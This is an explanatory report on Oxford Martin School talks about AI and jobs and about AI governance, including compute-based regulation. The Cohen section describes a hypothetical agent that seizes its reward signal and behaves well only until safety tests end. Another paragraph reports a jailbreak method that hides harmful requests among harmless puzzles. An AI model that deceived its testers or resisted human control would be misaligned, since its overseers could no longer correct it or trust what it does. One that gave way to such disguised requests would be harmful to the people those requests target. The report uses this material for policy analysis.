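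In the Oxford Martin School transcript, Frey repeats the 47 percent figure and asks whether this wave of automation differs from earlier ones. During the decades of early industrialisation known as Engels' pause, the British economy grew but ordinary wages hardly did. Factories replaced skilled craftsmen with cheap labour, including children, whom Frey calls the robots of the industrial revolution. Workers petitioned Parliament and rioted, and the government sent a larger army against the machine-breaking Luddites than Wellington had first taken to fight Napoleon in the Peninsular War.

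Frey saw a parallel in the United States, where the wages of men with no more than a high school degree had been falling for four decades. He linked automation to the swing towards Donald Trump in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016. He also showed dockworkers on strike against autonomous cargo trucks and joked that there was no conspiracy to automate 47 percent of jobs. The trap in the book's title is that people who lose from a technology may block it, and everyone then loses the long-run benefits.

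Frey still relied on the three bottlenecks. He said it was "almost inconceivable" that an algorithm could persuade, negotiate and motivate colleagues in the foreseeable future. But he also warned against underestimating machines, because they don't have to do tasks the way people do. Engineers automated laundry by building the washing machine rather than a robot that carries water from a well and scrubs clothes by hand.

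Frey said more about policy when answering the audience's questions than he did in the lecture. An investor asked what he would do with a magic wand. Frey rejected the idea that one big problem needs one big solution, such as a universal basic income. He gave the example of Malmö, a Swedish city that declined when its shipyard closed and recovered once a bridge connected it to jobs in Copenhagen. Another listener asked whether handmade goods could provide work. Frey thought they could, but mostly in places with rich customers, which are not the places that automation has hurt.

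When asked about a robot tax, Frey saw no reason to single out robots, which raise productivity, and preferred to rebalance taxes between capital and labour. He agreed that green industries would create jobs, but doubted they would offer opportunities as broad as 20th-century factories did. When asked about the military, he said he hadn't looked into it.

### Two other views of work

Frey told his audience that he was "absolutely certain" there would be jobs in the future. The economist Daniel Susskind, Richard Susskind's son, is much less sure. This account of his view comes from *A World Without Work* (2020), the book he presented in his talk at the School, not from the recording.

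Susskind says that machines substitute for workers in some tasks but also complement them by making the economy richer and raising demand for the tasks that remain. In the past, the second effect has been stronger. But it helps workers only if people are better than machines at the tasks for which demand grows, and Susskind thinks we have no right to assume this will always be so. As machines take on more tasks, there may eventually be too little well-paid work for everyone, even for people with the right skills in the right place.

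Frey and Susskind agree that machines can do a job without imitating people, but they disagree about whether enough work will remain for people. Frey expects new kinds of work that we can't yet name, just as nobody in 1900 foresaw software engineers, so he sees the main problem as helping people who lose out through the transition. Susskind treats the transition as the first problem and a lasting shortage of work as the second. He therefore supports a conditional basic income, while Frey prefers many smaller measures. The historical record favours Frey's view but can't settle the matter, because Susskind argues that the future may differ from the past in this respect.

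Gina Neff's 2021 talk is about the work that AI requires. This summary is based on her hospital research with colleagues, including the 2020 article *Who Does the Work of Data?*, and not on the recording. "Data work" means collecting, checking, organising and interpreting data to make it usable. Nurses and clerical staff often do this work and get little credit for it.

Neff's research bears on the 47 percent estimate because Frey and Osborne's experts assumed, when they labelled occupations, that the necessary data would be available. Neff studies the people who make it available. The 2013 paper gives medical records technicians a score of 0.91, yet a hospital that buys an AI system may at first need more of the work they do. Neff's research suggests that counting the tasks a machine can take over leaves out the tasks it creates. It doesn't show that jobs like these will last, and AI may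 learn to do data work too.

### Generative AI and the 2025 talk

In 2023, Frey and Osborne reconsidered the bottlenecks in light of language models. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they partly conceded that they had underestimated automation. They now thought AI could potentially do any task that a person can do remotely, including much persuasion and negotiation. They expected face-to-face relationships to keep their value, and machines in the physical world to stay mostly in structured places such as warehouses.

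Frey and Osborne conceded less on creativity. They said AI could recombine existing styles, but asked what one would tell it to optimise to produce something entirely new. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs". This now looks too pessimistic. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof's construction is completely new. Frey and Osborne could fairly answer that a proof has a clear target, because a computer can check it, and that a new art form doesn't. But this defends a narrower claim than the one they made in 2013, when they gave mathematicians a score of 0.047.

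They also thought that language models might already be near their upper limit, and that larger ones would not greatly expand what could be automated without new breakthroughs. Progress since then counts against the first claim. The second is hard to test, since almost any large advance could be called a breakthrough.

Frey and Osborne's most useful idea may be their comparison with Uber. Satellite navigation meant that drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets, so more people could do the job. When Uber entered a city, taxi drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent, but the drivers did not disappear. Frey and Osborne expected AI to have a similar effect on writers, designers and programmers, with more competition and lower pay for skilled workers but few outright job losses.

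Frey's next talk at the School, on 15 October 2025, presented his book on why technological progress stalls. According to the event page, the Oxford Martin School's *How Progress Ends* (2025), decentralised societies are good at exploring new technologies, but scaling them up requires bureaucracy, and countries stagnate when their institutions fail to adapt. The School has the video, but the details below come from Super Data Science's *AI, Automation and the Future of Work* (2025), an interview about the book from three weeks earlier.

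There, Frey argued that automation alone creates little lasting growth. If people had only automated existing work since 1800, we would have cheap textiles and productive farms but no antibiotics, aircraft or computers. He said AI must create new industries to bring broad prosperity, and he worried that new firms now create fewer jobs than they used to. He also applied the Uber argument to work across borders. An accountant in Manila earns a small fraction of what one in New York does, and if AI narrows the gap in what they can produce, the work may move to Manila, affecting the New York accountant in the same way as automation.

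The danger has changed from talk to talk. In 2014, machines threatened mainly low-paid workers. In 2019, the danger was that people who lost out to automation might block it. By 2025, Frey feared that established firms and rigid institutions would use AI to do old things more cheaply, and that professionals would face the competition. The belief that human work survives where something new is needed has not changed.

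### What the 2026 evidence can show

The most favorable evidence for the 2023 reappraisal comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), a benchmark that measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, in fields such as design, architecture and animation. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026).

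This result supports the rule that AI can potentially do remote work, and it counts against the 2013 scores, which were among the lowest of all for architects (0.018) and animators (0.015). But the index measures finished projects, not jobs. A freelance project comes with a written brief, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. Even the best model fell short on most projects, and a firm has to pay someone to identify which ones. Like the 47 percent figure, the result measures what machines can do, not whether employers have replaced anybody.

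The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not from layoffs, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause.

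The pattern fits Frey's later warnings better than the 2013 paper's prediction that low-paid work would suffer most. However, the figures don't show what caused the fall. Firms hired heavily after the pandemic and may have had enough staff, and higher interest rates also discouraged hiring. The fall began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, which seems too soon for AI to explain the first part of it. Work moving to Manila would also produce a fall in these figures, whether or not AI had made the move possible.

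"White-collar" is also too broad a category to test the scores, because it combines payroll clerks (0.97) with software developers (0.042). A breakdown by occupation and firm would be far more informative than the total. If AI is the cause, the gap should be widest in the occupations where AI is most capable and in the firms that use it most, and it should keep growing as the models improve.

Frey and Osborne considered 47 percent of US employment to be at high risk, or about 65 million jobs in 2010. Even if AI had caused the entire shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that would be little more than 2 percent of the number at high risk, 13 years into their "decade or two".

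## Talks on governing AI

No recording in the School's portal series is mainly about regulating AI. Most of the School's recorded talks on the subject come from AIGI and are on the School's website and YouTube channel. Robert Trager, a scholar of international relations, leads AIGI with Maike Osborne, co-author of the 47 percent estimate.

### Which events have recordings

The *Past Events* list of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) has nine entries from February 2024 to November 2025, two of them social gatherings. It marks only two events as online: a lecture by Lisa Monaco, then US Deputy Attorney General, and a panel on compute providers, which rent out the computing power used to train and run AI models.

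The list gives only a room for Jeffrey Ding's book talk, but GovAI's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers with Jeffrey Ding* (2024) confirms that it was also streamed live. The list also leaves out a recorded talk by Julia Morse and an online seminar by Ritwik Gupta of Berkeley. The table adds these and two School events from 2026.

| Speaker and subject | Date | Online at the time | Public recording |
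|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Monaco, AI in criminal justice | 14 February 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Michael Cohen, regulating advanced AI | 25 March 2024 | No stream announced | None known |
| Panel on compute providers | 26 April 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Ritwik Gupta, data and AI governance | 14 October 2024 | Yes, by video call | None known |
| Naima Green-Riley, Chinese messaging on Western social media | 19 November 2024 | No stream announced | None known |
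| Jeffrey Ding, technology and great powers | 26 November 2024 | Yes | Perhaps at the live-stream address |
| Juraj Čorba, global AI governance | 27 November 2024 | No stream announced | None known |
| Julia Morse, historical analogies | 30 April 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Julie Owono, Meta's Oversight Board | 12 June 2025 | Listed as online | Link promised, none known |
| Maximilian Kasy, who controls AI | 5 March 2026 | Yes | Yes |
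| Andrew Sutton, finance and AI risk | 12 October 2026 | Announced as online | None known |

AIGI dates the compute panel to 24 April. The School's event page and OxTalks, the university's events calendar, both give 26 April, so the earlier date is probably a mistake.

Much of AIGI's work happens in meetings that the public can't watch. In November 2025 it held a closed-door dialogue in New Delhi before India's AI summit, with Indian officials and staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its published summary reports calls for shared standards that suit poorer countries, but mostly doesn't attribute views to individuals (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). AIGI also helped convene a workshop in Shanghai that year on emergencies caused by AI. The recordings therefore show what AIGI's speakers tell the public, which may differ from what officials and companies tell each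 other.

### Regulating AI through the cloud

Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School opened the April 2024 panel with a presentation. Trager then joined a discussion with Noa Zilberman, an Oxford engineer, and Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford Internet Institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Governing through the cloud* (2024). Lehdonvirta was the only one of the five who had not co-written the paper under discussion, so his remarks are probably the best starting point for a viewer looking for criticism. The Oxford Martin School has the video, but the proposal below comes from the paper.

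*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should make compute providers legally responsible for helping to regulate AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few large companies rent out many of them. A regulator can deal with those companies more easily than with everyone who might write AI software.

*Governing Through the Cloud* gives cloud providers four roles. They would secure AI systems and data centres against theft and attack, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, and verify that customers follow the rules. They could also enforce the rules, for example by cutting off access for customers who break them.

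The paper uses President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as a case study. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). It also directed the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring US providers to report some foreign customers who trained large models.

Suppose a customer rents 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and we can assume it averages 40 percent of that in practice. The time needed to reach the threshold is then:

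10²⁶ / (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

That is about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

The provider already knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, because it sends the bill. It may not know how hard the chips worked, but it can calculate the minimum chip-hours needed to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At full speed, that is about 28 million chip-hours, or half that with less precise arithmetic. A customer who has used less than the minimum can't have crossed the threshold, so the provider has no reason to look further.

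For a customer above the limit, the provider would need to find out whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. Training tends to keep all the chips busy for weeks and move a lot of data between them, whereas the load from answering questions rises and falls with demand. If the pattern suggests training, the provider could record the run, compare it with what the customer has declared and notify the regulator. A stricter law could require the customer to have a licence before the run passed the threshold, and require the provider to stop the run if the customer had none.

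One objection is privacy. Companies store trade secrets in the cloud, and even a record of chip use could reveal to a rival when a new model is coming. Heim and his co-authors reply that providers can estimate the type of work and the amount of computing from non-confidential information, most of which they already have. The rule would also affect few customers, because the runs it covers cost nearly $140 million each. This is a good answer for record keeping but a weaker one for verification, because billing data can't show what a model learned from or what it can do. Heim and his co-authors accept that balancing confidentiality against risk is a critical challenge.

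Customers could also evade the rule by splitting their computing between providers. Someone who divided the 69 million chip-hours equally between four providers would use about 17 million at each, below the 28 million limit. A regulator could catch this by adding up the four companies' records, but not if one of the companies was in a country that didn't share them, so Heim and colleagues consider international cooperation essential. Cooperation would not help with developers such as Google that own their data centres, because the provider would be checking its own company.

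More efficient training is the most serious problem for the threshold itself. If better methods cut the computation needed to train a model from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, the rule would no longer cover that model, although it would be just as capable as the models the rule was written for.

Lowering the threshold as methods improve would strengthen the privacy objection, because at 10²⁵ operations the bill in the example falls to about $14 million, which many more companies can afford. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI)'s *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) reports that experts whom AIGI surveyed supported thresholds for advanced AI but disagreed about basing them on computing power. They preferred to combine technical measures with information about how a system is used.

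The case for involving compute providers is stronger than the case for the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments, however efficient the methods become, so a provider's records could still help a regulator see which companies are able to build advanced systems. The finished models would then have to be tested to find out which are dangerous.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A law California passed later that year uses the same threshold but places its duties on developers, not on the companies that rent them chips.

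### Agents that nobody can test safely

Michael Cohen, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, doubted that tests could do this job for some systems. The Oxford Martin School's *'Regulating advanced AI systems' with Michael Cohen* (2024) announced a talk about who should be allowed to build such systems. This account relies on the article Cohen was presenting, which *Science* published 11 days later.

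In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) examine AI systems that plan over long periods to maximize reward, a signal developers use to tell the system how well it is doing. If people can withhold the reward, a capable enough agent has a reason to stop them, perhaps by taking control of the signal and of anything that threatens it.

Such an agent could also defeat a safety test by behaving well until it ended, as Bostrom described. To prevent this, the testers could give the agent a real chance to escape human control, but an agent that failed might then cause the disaster the test was meant to prevent. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to make them. Bostrom, by contrast, mostly asked how to make a superintelligence safe.

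The main objection is that a regulator could not tell where the ban should begin. It would have to decide whether an agent was too capable before anyone had built it, so it could not rely on the usual tests. It could use computing power as a proxy for capability, but that becomes less reliable as training gets more efficient. A cautiously low limit might ban useful agents that carry out long projects for businesses, while one set too high would let through the systems that Cohen fears.

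Cohen could answer that regulators often have to draw a rough line, and that a rough line is better than none if a mistake would be irreversible. This argument is persuasive for agents far more capable than today's. It is less persuasive for agents near the line, where developers can learn from weaker systems and examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. The disagreement probably depends on whether lessons from weaker agents apply to stronger ones, which nobody has settled.

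AIGI's leaders are more hopeful about measurement than Cohen. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, argue that existing instruments can't show whether AI is slipping out of human control, but that better ones offer a realistic way to restrain both AI and the companies that own it. Cohen thinks no behavioural test would be good enough for some agents. On either view, regulators today have no test that could justify approving such an agent.

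Research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) gives another reason not to rely on a passed test. AIGI reports that its researchers got past the safeguards of four 2025 models in 94 to 100 percent of attempts by hiding harmful requests behind long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving. This differs from the failure Cohen describes because the models weren't deceiving anybody, but it shows that a model can refuse the requests its testers thought of and still comply with a version they didn't think of.

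### Monaco on AI and crime

Monaco focused on people who misuse AI. The Oxford Martin School has the recording of the lecture and the panel that followed. The summary below relies mainly on *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, the text the Justice Department released as prepared for delivery. Anyone quoting Monaco should therefore check the video.

Monaco said the department already used AI to trace the sources of opioids, to sort the more than one million tips the FBI receives each year, and to organise evidence in large cases. But AI could also amplify discrimination, speed up the production of child sexual abuse material and make crime easier for people with little skill. Monaco said it may be "the sharpest blade yet" among double-edged technologies, as the Oxford Martin School's *US Deputy Attorney General launches AI criminal justice initiative* also reports.

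Monaco's main legal argument was that existing laws still apply when a criminal uses AI, so fixing prices with an algorithm is still illegal. She said prosecutors would seek longer sentences where AI made a crime more dangerous, just as American courts give longer sentences for crimes committed with a gun. She also launched Justice AI, a six-month consultation with academics, companies and civil society that would contribute to a report to the president.

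The comparison with guns fits a fraudster who clones thousands of voices better than one who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter. Monaco's condition that AI must make the crime significantly more dangerous would in principle exclude the second case, but courts would have to decide what counts as significant. Longer sentences may not deter many offenders, since criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the punishment.

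The department published its report on AI in criminal justice in December 2024. Seven weeks later, Trump revoked the order that had called for it. White House guidance from April 2025 kept some safeguards. It requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, and classifies many police uses as high-impact.

Monaco thought existing law was mostly enough. Congress added to it in May 2025 by making it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department, which Monaco had wanted to take the lead on AI misuse, to set up a task force to challenge some state AI laws in court.

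### Nations and institutions

Governments may resist limits on AI because they expect the country that leads in it to dominate the others. The Oxford Martin School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) summarises the view of Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, that a country gains power more by spreading a technology through its economy than by inventing it first.

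One case in Ding's book is the rivalry between Germany and the United States before the First World War. Germany led in chemicals, but America trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought better machine tools into one industry after another. If AI works the same way, training workers and helping firms to adopt it may matter more than having the best model a few months early. That would also weaken the objection that safety rules might make a country lose the AI race. Ding's theory could fail for AI if the leading country can use its models to build better ones so quickly that others never catch up. Earlier technologies could not do that, so their history is a limited guide to AI.

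Čorba, a Slovak official who chairs the OECD's working party on AI governance, spoke the next day. The Oxford Martin School's *'Allure and limits of global governance of AI' with Juraj Čorba* (2024) lists the questions for the event, including what the United Nations could realistically achieve and whether rival blocs would form, but doesn't give the answers. UN members had just adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. They set up both in August 2025. Neither can force a country or company to act, which suggests that, so far, the UN can realistically achieve shared evidence and discussion.

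In a recorded talk, Morse, a visiting fellow at AIGI, discussed whether existing international institutions are good models for governing AI. People who fear an AI arms race often propose copying the nuclear institutions, while those who worry more about uncertainty want something like the UN's climate panel. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Back to the future?* (2025), Morse argues that each of these bodies grew out of particular political conditions, many of which don't match those of AI. Nuclear inspectors, for example, can look for uranium and large plants, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy.

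Owono discussed Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created and which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. She is a founding member. The Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring AI accountability* describes the board as the only outside body that can issue binding decisions for a technology company. The board also makes nonbinding recommendations. By its own count in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, it has made more than 300, and Meta has carried out 75 percent of them.

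In that figure, a small change of wording counts as much as a major reform. Meta also ended its US fact-checking programme in January 2025, one of its biggest recent changes, without waiting for the Board's advice. An AI company could copy the Board for complaints about individual answers or banned accounts. But the Board would be a poor template for deciding whether to release a dangerous system, because it mostly reviews decisions after Meta has made them, and a released system may be impossible to recall.

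### The 2026 talks

Kasy, an Oxford economist, gave the School's only 2026 talk on AI with a known public recording. According to the description of his book that accompanies the Oxford Martin School's *The Means of Prediction* (2026), the real conflict over AI is between the people who control the machines and everyone else. Control depends on data, computing power, expertise and energy, which Kasy calls the means of prediction. He wants democratic control over the objectives that AI systems pursue. Frey hosted the event, according to INET Oxford's *The Means of Prediction*.

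Kasy's view raises a problem for the plan to regulate AI through cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the computing power that others rent, and they also build or invest in AI models. Having these companies keep records and enforce the rules would give them more information about their competitors and more power over those rivals. A law could limit this by letting only a public regulator order a shutdown. But democratic control wouldn't remove Cohen's worry, because an agent that nobody can safely test is dangerous no matter who chooses its goals.

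The latest AI event on record is Sutton's talk of 12 October 2026. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The dual role of the financial system in AI risk* (2026), Sutton, a former banker and a visiting fellow at the School, planned to discuss how AI could disrupt markets, lending and payments, and how finance could reduce the risks of AI. Insurers, for example, could charge careless developers more. This should work best for common, fairly small losses, such as those from faulty lending decisions, because insurers can use past claims to set prices. They have no past claims for an unprecedented catastrophe, and a large enough one would bankrupt the insurer before it could pay.
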